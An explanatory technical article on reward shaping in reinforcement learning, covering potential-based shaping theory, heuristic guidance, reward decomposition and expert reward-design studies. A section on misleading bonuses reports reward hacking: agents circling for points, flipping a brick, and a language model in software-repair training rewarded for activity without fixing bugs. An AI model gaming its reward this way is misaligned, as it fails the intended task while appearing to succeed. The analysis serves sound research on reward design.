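The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, V*(s). In the corridor of A, B, C and the goal, it made every correct step worth 0 and every wrong one an immediate loss. In general, the average shaped reward for an action is then

E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This reward is zero for the best action and negative for any other, by the amount of return lost by taking that action, so the agent can choose correctly from the next reward alone.

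Laud and DeJong built a theory on this idea. Their reward horizon is, roughly, the number of moves the agent must look ahead before the rewards reliably identify the best first move. In the corridor with the key, the horizon is seven at the start, because the agent gets the goal reward on the seventh move. An agent that tested every plan of that length would have 2⁷, or 128, to try. If the first reward separated the good first move from the bad one, the agent would have only two moves to try.

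A simple algorithm that tests plans in this way, one state at a time, has a proven bound on the number of episodes it needs. The bound grows exponentially with the reward horizon, but it depends on the number of states that good policies visit, not on the size of the whole environment. A bonus that shortens the horizon can therefore greatly reduce the amount of experience needed.

They then tried ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a bonus that had worked well in their earlier research and varied only how often the agent received it, giving the average at the end of each interval. With a bonus after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It needed 2,700 episodes with a bonus every five actions, 4,500 with one every fifteen, and 7,000 with none. The bonus therefore made learning five times as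 fast when given after every action, but only about 1.6 times as fast when given every fifteen actions.

### Telling the algorithm to plan less

Even with a perfect potential, an ordinary algorithm doesn't know that it can stop looking ahead. It keeps the original discount factor and goes on trying to estimate distant rewards. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed the discount factor as well. Given a guess h(s) at the optimal values, their method (HuRL) trains the agent with

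reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)  discount factor: λγ

When λ is 1, this is the original task. When λ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and if h equals V*, the average of that reward is the action's true Q-value. On B, that value is 0.9 for stepping forward and 0.73 for stepping back. During training λ rises towards 1, so the agent relies on the guess early and on its own experience later.

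When λ is below 1, a bad guess can change which policy is best. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states where the best policy is always to go right. They used the values of a policy that moved at random as one guess and those of a short-sighted policy as another. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose in the same direction as the true ones. With λ at 0.5, its guess led to the optimal policy, while the short-sighted policy's guess did not. Adding a constant to the guess h has no effect in this method, because only the differences in h between states matter.

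Cheng and colleagues also tested HuRL on a simulated robot arm that received −1 on every step until it reached a target. The guess was based on the distance from the arm's tip to the target. Over 30 runs, the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, struggled to learn. They report that it did even worse with the guess added as a potential-based bonus, and suggest that the bonus disrupted learning by changing the scale of the rewards. HuRL reached the best performance much faster than either.

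The comparison is a little unfair to potential-based shaping. The base algorithm was tuned on the original reward, and λ was then tuned for HuRL, but "Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning" describes no separate tuning for the potential-based version, whose distance term was multiplied by 100. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, provides better evidence that a shorter horizon helps. The best λ there was about 0.95, and performance dropped when λ was raised above 0.98.

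### Which states the agent can leave unexplored

Without prior knowledge, an agent may have to visit every state at least once, since any of them could hold the reward. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much of this exploration a designer's guess can remove. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ and a factor β of at least 1 such that, for every state and time step,

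V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The guess may be wrong by a different amount in each state, but after multiplication by β it must never be too low.

Gupta and colleagues modified UCBVI, an algorithm that counts the results of past moves to build a model of the environment. UCBVI plans with an exploration bonus for actions it has seldom tried, so its value estimates stay too high until experience brings them down. Normally this bonus is roughly proportional to H/√N, where H is the length of an episode and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Gupta and colleagues scale it by Ṽ instead of H, so the agent spends less effort on states that the designer considers poor. They also cap the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s).

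Suppose an episode lasts ten moves, the goal lies two squares to the right, and the agent earns 1 for every move it spends at the goal. Going straight there is worth 8. Stepping left first leaves nine moves and a walk of three squares, so it is worth 6. If the designer guesses 6 for the square on the left and β is 1.2, the cap there is 7.2. The estimate for going right stays at 8 or above, so after a few tries the agent stops going left and never explores the squares beyond. If β is 1.5, the cap is 9, and the agent can't rule out the left side from the guess alone.

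The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal agent. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is

H · β · Ṽ_max · √(S_remain · A · T)

where Ṽ_max is the largest guessed value and A is the number of actions. S_remain counts the states that the agent can reach without taking an action the guess rules out. Ordinary UCBVI has every state under the square root. Ruling out half of them would therefore cut this term by about 30%, and a smaller Ṽ_max would cut it further. A second term covers the cost of discovering which actions to drop. It grows only logarithmically with T, but it gets larger when the margin is narrow (0.8 in the example).

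Simulations in small mazes fit the theory. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and half the maze was irrelevant, but much smaller in a single corridor, which had no such half to rule out. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the exploration bonus, and doing both worked best. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very loose guesses hurt, especially in the corridors.

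The bound applies to this one algorithm, with a table of states and fixed-length episodes. The algorithm knows the reward function from the outset and has to learn only what its moves do. It doesn't add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary agent with a potential-based bonus would gain as much. The theorem also doesn't show how to get a good guess. In the simulations, Gupta and colleagues made theirs by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, which they could do only because they had already solved the mazes.

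The two theories also differ on which errors are safer. Gupta and colleagues need a guess that is never too low, because their algorithm uses it as a cap, and a low cap could make the agent abandon the best route. Cheng and colleagues prefer a guess that is never too high, because their agent receives it as reward and would be drawn to any state whose value is guessed too high. A designer therefore has to know how the algorithm will use a guess before deciding whether to err high or low.

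### Gains in grids, robots and Minecraft

In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell tested potentials that a person could quickly write down. In the first experiment, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal would therefore progress roughly 0.8 squares per move, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight steps away got −10. They also tried half that potential, which kept the proportions between squares but made every value too small in magnitude.

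In the second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where *t* is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and *n* is the number of flags collected so far. It starts at −0.9*t* and rises by *t*/5 with each flag. A second version used a finer estimate. Learning was faster with shaping, but the grids were small, and a plain distance was close to the true value of each square.

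It matters that the flag potential keeps its value after the agent leaves the flag. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) found that a potential that is high only at the subgoals works badly. In the corridor, suppose B is a subgoal with a potential of 0.5 and every other square has a potential of 0. Stepping onto B earns 0.45, but the next move earns −0.5 even if it is the right one. Okudo and Yamada instead used a potential that rises with each subgoal reached and doesn't drop afterward. With subgoals chosen by human participants, their agent learned faster than agents using the comparison methods on two navigation tasks and a robot picking task.

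The gains look smaller on harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally more. They were easier to tune, however, because they were much less sensitive to their scale. Both kinds of bonus are forms of shaping, so the comparison doesn't show how much shaping itself helped.

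Pocius, Isele and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Reward Shaping, Visual Hints, and Curriculum Learning*, set shaping against two other kinds of help in the video game Minecraft. A deep Q-learning agent moved forward constantly and had to steer to a target. The researchers trained 16 networks, one for each combination of

- four curricula (sequences of two practice rooms, such as an easier one followed by a harder one)
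- blue floor tiles as a visual hint, or none
- shaping, which subtracted the distance to the target from the reward, or none.

They then tested every network in 120 two-room layouts. The curriculum strongly affected how close the agent finished to the target (p < 0.0000001), and its combination with the tiles had an even stronger effect. Shaping had a significant effect only in combination with other factors (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05), although it seemed to have more influence on the time taken and the number of actions.

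This is weak evidence against shaping in general. The bonus was a plain distance penalty rather than the difference of potentials that the theorem requires, and the tests measured the networks' performance after training, not how quickly they learned. The researchers also trained only one network per combination. A lucky or unlucky training run would affect all 120 of a network's tests, and the statistics can't separate that luck from the effect of the curriculum or the tiles.

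### The same potential, shifted by a constant

An agent can learn slowly even when the potential ranks all states correctly. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the agent's starting Q-values. If every entry in the table starts at Q₀, the first update to an action raises its value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀.

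In the corridor with the ideal potential, correct steps earn a reward of 0 and the worst mistake earns −0.19. If all entries start at 1, the threshold is 0.1, so even a correct step lowers its own entry and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. If they start at −2, the threshold is −0.2, so every mistake raises its entry and the agent repeats whatever it happened to do first. Müller and Kudenko saw both failures on a 25 × 25 grid. With the ideal potential and starting values of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it converged quickly, though it took longer to settle.

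They fix this by shifting the potential. Adding a constant *c* to the potential of every state except the end states changes the bonus by −(1 − γ)c for each step that doesn't reach an end state. The designer can choose *c* to cancel both the usual reward per step and the effect of the starting values. They tested three starting values with several shifts on a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

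They then tested a deep Q-network, whose starting values they could not set directly. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill, and it receives a reward of −1 on every step. The potential was the car's speed. Only two of the shifts they tried let the agent solve the task reliably. The better one subtracted 100 from every potential, which at a γ of 0.99 adds 1 to the reward for each step and so cancels the penalty. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. It learned faster than without shaping when the shift lowered the step reward or left it unchanged, but scored close to zero when the shift raised it. These results are averages over ten training runs.

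A large shift causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential must be zero. If every other state has a potential near −100, ending the episode adds about +100 to the reward, even if time simply ran out. On a grid with a penalty per step, some of Müller and Kudenko's agents kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. Those agents never found the goal, while the others learned very quickly.

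### A distance that ignores a wall

No constant can fix a potential that ranks the states wrongly. Suppose the goal is two squares to the agent's right, behind a wall that the agent must get round by walking two squares down, two across and two back up. The designer sets the potential to minus the distance to the goal but forgets the wall. The start then has a potential of −2, the square below it −3 and the corner below that −4. With γ at 0.9, the bonuses are as follows.

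| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Push against the wall at the start | +0.2 |
| First step down, towards the way round | −0.7 |
| Second step down | −0.6 |
| Back up to the start after one step down | +1.2 |

The theorem still holds. If reaching the goal earns 1, the route round the wall is worth 2.59 in total and pushing against the wall forever is worth 2. But an agent that starts with a table of zeros soon learns to prefer pushing, and if it does step down, it prefers to come back. If it takes a random action 10% of the time, then early in learning, once it has these preferences, it will take both steps down in a row about once in 1,600 attempts. An agent without the bonus would still be choosing at random among four equally valued moves and would take both steps once in 16 attempts.

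The false preferences fade slowly, because the agent has to update its estimates for moves it avoids and so rarely makes. Adding 4 to every potential except the goal's would turn the reward for pushing into a penalty of 0.2, but the first step down would then bring a penalty of 1.1. The designer has to measure the distance along a route the agent can walk. The first step down then earns 1.5, compared with 0.6 for pushing, but someone has to say where the wall is before that distance can be calculated.

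## Bonuses that mislead the agent

The potential that ignored the wall slowed the agent down, but reaching the goal was still its best plan. A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can make some other behaviour the best plan, and a better learning algorithm will just find that behaviour sooner. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written while failing the task the designer intended. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) find the term unfair to the agent because it has correctly maximised a faulty reward.

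### Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles and collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal, much like the corridor agent that received a flat bonus for each forward step. A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would have removed the incentive to circle, as potentials did in the corridor.

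Such a loop does less harm in some tasks. In the pole-balancing test of Harutyunyan and colleagues, one agent received a plain bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. It could keep collecting the bonus only while the pole stayed up, which was also the task, so it did not fail as badly as the agent that received plain advice on their grid. The bonus still distorted the task slightly, because the agent earned nothing extra when the pole was perfectly upright.

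Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a similar case from David Andre and Astro Teller, whose agent was learning to play soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the agent for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. If the designers had instead used a potential of 1 for states where the agent touches the ball and 0 for all others, vibrating would have earned nothing, as with the loops in the corridor. This potential would have been safe but not very useful, because it would have given the agent no hint about where to kick the ball.

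*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case, an OpenAI agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The designers added no bonus and used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

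Potential-based shaping could not have prevented the circling. The score was the environment reward, so circling was the best policy for the original task, and by the theorem, adding a potential does not change the best policy. The designers would have had to make finishing the race the environment reward. They could then have used the points collected so far as a potential, set to zero at the end of the race, so that points guided the agent without adding to its total reward.

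### A measurement that the agent can meet the wrong way

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. When the red brick is in place, its bottom face is one brick's height above the table, so they rewarded the height of that face. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which put its bottom face at about the right height without any stacking.

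The bottom face was at the same height on a stacked brick and an overturned one, and overturning a brick is much easier than stacking it. If the reward is 1 on every move while the bottom face is at that height, and γ is 0.9, overturning the brick and leaving it there is worth 10, so the agent did not need to repeat anything.

If the same height were used as a potential, the agent would earn 0.9 for turning the brick over and lose 0.1 on every move afterwards. These amounts add up to zero, so a separate reward for a finished stack would decide which policy was best. But learning might still go badly, because the agent would immediately lose 1 for turning the brick back the right way up. An agent that discovered the flip early could stay stuck on it for a long time, as the agent at the wall did. The potential-based form keeps a bad measurement from changing which policy is best, but it doesn't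 correct the measurement, so a designer would still need to check which way up the brick was.

### Activity in place of progress

Some bonuses reward the agent for things people do on the way to success, whether or not success follows. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem even though nobody wrote the reward by hand. Contractors watched pairs of clips from Atari games, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward from their choices, and the agent trained on that reward without seeing the game's score.

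The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tried to guide the agent anyway. In Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues also found "reward pits", where the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and this preference trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

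In all three games, agents trained on human choices did clearly worse than agents trained on simulated choices that followed the true score. Mislabelled clips explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. Making the learned reward potential-based would not have helped, because the agent had no separate task reward to preserve.

A more recent case comes from language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. The training set had about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model worked by typing commands in a sealed environment, and at first it earned a reward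 of 1 if the program's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails and gets 0, the rewards don't differ, so the model can't learn from them. Nearly every attempt by this model failed.

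Verma went through six versions. Entropy, in the table, measures how varied the model's choices are.

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass-or-fail reward only | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens (word fragments) |
| 2 | Two terms to stabilise training | The run survived but oscillated |
| 3 | Stronger stabilisers, different learning rate | Stable entropy, declining reward |
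| 4 | Partial credit, and a new way of averaging the loss | First stable reward signal, early overfitting |
| 5 | About 280–300 problems, constant learning rate | Collapse at steps 18–22 |
| 6 | Lower, declining learning rate, stronger stabilisers, at most 10 turns | Stable to step 146, but no new ability to fix bugs |

The partial credit rewarded activities such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. If each of these three earns 0.1, four failed attempts at one bug might receive 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 instead of four zeros. The average is 0.15, so the model learns to act more like the two attempts that scored above it, although neither came any closer to fixing the bug.

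When Verma stopped the last version, only about 5% of attempts passed any test. According to Verma, partial credit supplied the missing signal, but it rewarded activity, so the model made more edits, ran more tests and made more changes that solved nothing.

The reported numbers support only part of that account. The average reward fell slightly, from 0.196 at step 16 to about 0.181 at the end, and the highest was about 0.37. With so few attempts passing a test, most of the average must have come from partial credit. If the model had steadily learned to earn more partial credit without repairing bugs, the average should have risen. The gain may have come before step 16, or one kind of activity may have replaced another. It's safer to conclude that the partial credit didn't teach the model to repair bugs than that it taught the model to do something else.

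The cause is also uncertain, because Verma changed the loss in the same version that introduced partial credit. Verma lists other reasons for the failure, including tests that almost never passed, a model too small for the task and too few problems. These are one person's logs from single runs, and no run tried partial credit that tracked the repair more closely.

A potential-based bonus would have had a different problem here. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that training for language models commonly sets γ to 1 and that nearly all methods assign credit from the total reward of a whole attempt. With a potential of zero at the end, the bonuses in every attempt at the same bug would sum to −Φ(s₀), so subtracting the group's average would cancel them. The model would have had no reason to look busy, but it would also have lost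 the signal that partial credit restored. An algorithm would have to credit each turn separately to benefit from the potential.

### How often designers get rewards wrong

Famous failures don't show how common such mistakes are. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The aim is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

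The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the task exactly, but many algorithms learn faster with some reward for drinking.

Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task. Booth and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to experts judging how good each situation was compared with the others, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

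A made-up example shows how that goes wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. This order looks right. But suppose food and water are six steps apart, and the agent can eat for ten steps before it becomes thirsty. It earns 3 walking to the food and 10 eating, then loses 6 walking back thirsty, for a total of 7 over 22 steps. An agent that stays beside the water and drinks whenever it becomes thirsty earns about 8 in the same time without ever eating.

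If quenched thirst had been a potential, the agent would have gained nothing by waiting by the water. A potential-based bonus depends on the states before and after a move, so four numbers attached to single states cannot express it. The study therefore measures how often experts make mistakes when the format rules out the safe kind of shaping. People can make the same mistake with any format, and the study used a tiny game with an exact score.

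The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings, meaning that another reward would have done better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Booth and colleagues then tested 5,196 rewards for the game, leaving out those that obviously favoured staying at the water. Some that did well with one discount factor, learning rate or algorithm did badly with another, and the rankings of the rewards under different settings were largely uncorrelated. A designer who adjusts a bonus until the agent learns may therefore have found one that suits few other agents. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

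*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem. Designers choose a reward that works in the training situations they picture, but the same reward can mislead the agent on a kind of terrain they never pictured. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and plan cautiously in situations the designer did not have in mind.

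Published research contains the same mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found clear reward shaping in 13 and arguable cases in 2 more. The bonuses encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but not when the car in the next lane is swerving. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely, including eight of the 13 with clear shaping. None of those eight described the bonuses separately from the task reward or discussed whether the bonuses changed the best policy.

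Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate each car's total reward under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

This can easily happen when an agent is rewarded for distance. Suppose each kilometre earns 1, a collision carries a penalty of 3 and the journey is 10 kilometres. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 3, or 2, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 8 makes crashing halfway worse than staying parked, but the reward still favours driving over parking as long as the car goes more than 8 kilometres between collisions. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a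 drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter, and all the totals leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Neither detail changes the conclusion much. Potentials could have made the bonuses for lane position safe but could not have corrected the collision penalty, which belongs to the environment reward. The eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards had all used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they saw no spectacular loopholes in the trained cars, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward. Trial and error is less likely to reveal a collision penalty that is far too small.

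### Whether stronger agents make it worse

Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid agent got worse with practice because it found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly. This suggests that a faulty bonus may look harmless until the learner is strong enough to find such a loop.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated settings, including road traffic and blood-sugar control, and trained agents that differed in capability, for example in network size or training time. The more capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a certain point. For example, when the faulty reward was the average speed of traffic, larger networks learned to hold up cars waiting to join a highway, which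 let the cars already on it go faster.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models on a learned reward and checked the results against a second model that stood in for the true reward. A larger language model gained less from this training than a smaller one but did not exploit the learned reward more. Small models can also go wrong. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

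Testing a shaping bonus with a small agent doesn't show that the bonus is safe for a large one, unless it comes from a fixed potential. I expect this lesson from the 2022 experiments to last.

### The case for shaping

Verma still defends shaping, blaming bonuses that don't match the task and arguing that withholding all guidance can leave an agent with nothing to learn from.

The first half of the defence fits most of the cases, but "tracking the task" is harder to judge than it sounds. The bicycle moved closer to the goal each time it earned its bonus, so the bonus tracked the task on each of those moves and failed only over a whole lap. Booth and colleagues' experts made much the same error when they ranked single situations. The total bonus has to agree with the task for every sequence of actions the agent might take. CoastRunners doesn't fit the defence at all, since leaving out shaping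 would not have helped.

Blaming a failure on a bonus that did not track the task risks being circular, because anyone can say this afterwards. The defence is useful only if designers can spot a bad bonus before training, and Knox and colleagues' comparison of the parked car with the crash shows that they sometimes can. A designer writes down two sequences of events, one of which people would agree is better, and checks whether the better one gets the higher total reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the score may mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person really believes.

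The check would probably have caught the bicycle's circles and the overturned brick, if someone had thought of those behaviors. It could easily miss the problem with partial credit for software repair. A reward can rank every successful repair above every failure and still mislead a model that almost always fails, because the model learns mainly from differences between failures. The designer would also need to compare failed attempts by how close they came to a repair, which is much harder to judge.

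The evidence for the second half of the defence is also mixed. Verma's first version, which gave no partial credit, collapsed, but the second and third versions gave none either and survived thanks to the stabilising terms. The lack of guidance therefore doesn't explain the collapse by itself, though it does explain why the agent had so little to learn from. Ibarz and colleagues offer cleaner evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games in which rewards are hard to find, agents made no progress from preferences alone but learned to play when they also had recordings of an expert player.

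Those recordings guided the agent but weren't bonuses for progress. The agent first learned to imitate the expert and then trained on the learned reward. Knox and colleagues cite similar advice from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which recommends putting knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's starting policy or starting values and keeping the reward for what the designer wants achieved. Wiewiora showed that, for an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the starting values. Verma's next step was to have a stronger model guide the weaker one on every token it wrote, though Verma does not claim that this solved the software task.

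A designer may still want to change the reward temporarily. A realistic penalty for collisions can teach an agent that is just learning to drive that the safest course is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty in the true reward, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. The temporary reward may favour reckless driving early on, but by the end the agent is learning from the true reward.

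## Splitting the reward by object

Reward decomposition splits the reward into parts, often one per object, and the agent learns a separate value function for each. Unlike shaping, it does not change the total reward. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi et al., 2017) presents the best-known method, HRA.

### One head per component reward

The simplest test is a 10 × 10 grid. Fruit can appear on ten of the squares, and five of those hold a fruit at the start of each episode. Eating a fruit earns a reward of 1. An ordinary Q-learning agent has to learn values for about 64,000 states, one for each combination of its own position and the remaining fruit. The value of a single fruit depends only on the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, which makes 200 combinations.

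HRA starts by splitting the reward into n components:

R_env(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + R₂(s, a, s′) + … + R_n(s, a, s′)

In the grid, R₃ is 1 when the agent eats the fruit at location 3 and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many splits would add up to the full reward. Van Seijen and colleagues recommend one in which each component depends mainly on a few state variables, because that makes the component's value function easier to learn.

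Each component gets a head, the part of the agent that estimates Q-values for one component reward. In the basic version, head k learns by ordinary Q-learning, moving its estimate towards

R_k(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q_k(s′, b)

An aggregator then adds up the heads' estimates, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

Q_HRA(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_n(s, a)

Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, so every head learns from every move. For example, a step towards location 3 and away from location 7 provides training data for both locations' heads. If the heads are part of a neural network, they can share its lower layers, and training reduces the sum of their squared errors.

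The method needs a reward that is already divided into parts. In the corridor with the key, only reaching the goal earned a reward, so a head for the key would learn a value of zero everywhere. To avoid this, the designer would first have to add a reward for the key, which is a form of reward shaping.

Van Seijen and colleagues also give up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. They call the Q-function that training aims at the training target. A target is "consistent" if always choosing its highest-valued action gives an optimal policy for the environment reward, and "semi-consistent" if this gives a good policy but not an optimal one. The true optimal Q-values are consistent, and so are the Q-values of a task with a potential-based bonus. The sum of HRA's heads is generally not consistent, but the hope is that it is semi-consistent and much easier to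 learn. Because the definition sets no threshold for a "good" policy, semi-consistency can only be judged by experiment.

### An agent that never leaves the junction

Adding the heads' outputs can give badly wrong results. Suppose the agent stands at a junction with arms leading north, east and west and a wall to the south. Each arm has a fruit two steps in, worth 1, and γ is 0.9. After a step into the north arm, the north fruit is one step away, so its fully trained head values that step at 0.9. The other two fruits are three steps away, so their fully trained heads give 0.9³, or 0.729, each. The total is 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358.

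If the agent pushes against the south wall, it stays where it is and loses one move. Every fruit is still two steps away, so each head gives 0.9², or 0.81, and the total is 2.43. The agent therefore pushes against the wall, and because its position hasn't changed, it keeps doing so forever.

Both totals are too high. The best plan collects the fruits on the second, sixth and tenth moves, for a return of 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹, or 1.878. Wasting a move first reduces this to 1.690. The totals leave out the time spent walking between arms because each head's value is calculated as if the agent will go straight to that head's fruit after the next move, which it can't do for all three. HRA adds up the heads' separate maxima when it should take the maximum of their sum, and the sum of the maxima is never smaller. The error is largest in states where the heads' best next actions differ, which makes those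 states look better than they are.

The example comes from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), which calls the heads "advisors" and places like this junction "attractors". A state is an attractor if staying there would have a higher summed value than any move that leads away. The three-arm junction is an attractor whenever γ is above 0.5.

The agent stays at the junction because standing still has a higher summed value than entering an arm. A little randomness therefore doesn't free it, as it would free Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between food and water. If a random move takes the agent one step into an arm, it goes back, because returning to the junction has a summed value of 2.43 and going on to the fruit has 2.31. It would need two random moves in a row towards the fruit to reach it. After that, only two fruits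 are left and the agent no longer gets stuck, because entering an arm has a higher value than standing still (1.629 to 1.62).

Laroche and colleagues point out that the agent can also get stuck while moving, by wandering forever within a group of similar states without finishing anything.

They also prove that either of two conditions rules out attractors. The first is that no head assigns any action a lower value than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, since work on one job need not undo another, but navigation does not. The second applies to tasks without randomness or negative rewards in which the agent can undo every move, and requires a discount factor of at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With four directions, that limit is one third, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly affect the agent's choices.

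### Letting the heads learn from what the agent does

Russell and Zimdars described the flaw 14 years before HRA, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). They used the same design, in which each subagent has its own reward and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest summed Q-value. They found that the whole agent behaves suboptimally if each subagent uses Q-learning, but reaches a globally optimal policy if each uses Sarsa.

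Sarsa learns from the agent's actual next action, so all the heads evaluate the same behaviour. An agent that keeps standing still at the junction collects no reward, so each head repeatedly updates its value for standing still towards 0.9 times that value. The value therefore shrinks towards zero, and entering an arm soon has a higher estimated value.

Sarsa's weakness is that it learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory moves. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, wanted heads that describe the final policy instead. Their method, drQ, first finds the action that is best for the whole agent in the new state,

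a⁺ = the action b with the highest total Q₁(s′, b) + … + Q_n(s′, b)

and then moves every head towards R_k + γQ_k(s′, a⁺). If the agent at the junction visits the arms in a fixed order, the three heads settle at 0.9, 0.59 and 0.39 for entering the first arm. These add up to the true value of 1.878.

Laroche and colleagues had proposed the same update under the name "empathic" planning. They showed that if every head receives the full state, learning can settle only at the optimal values. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that heads stored in tables converge, both individually and in sum, under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

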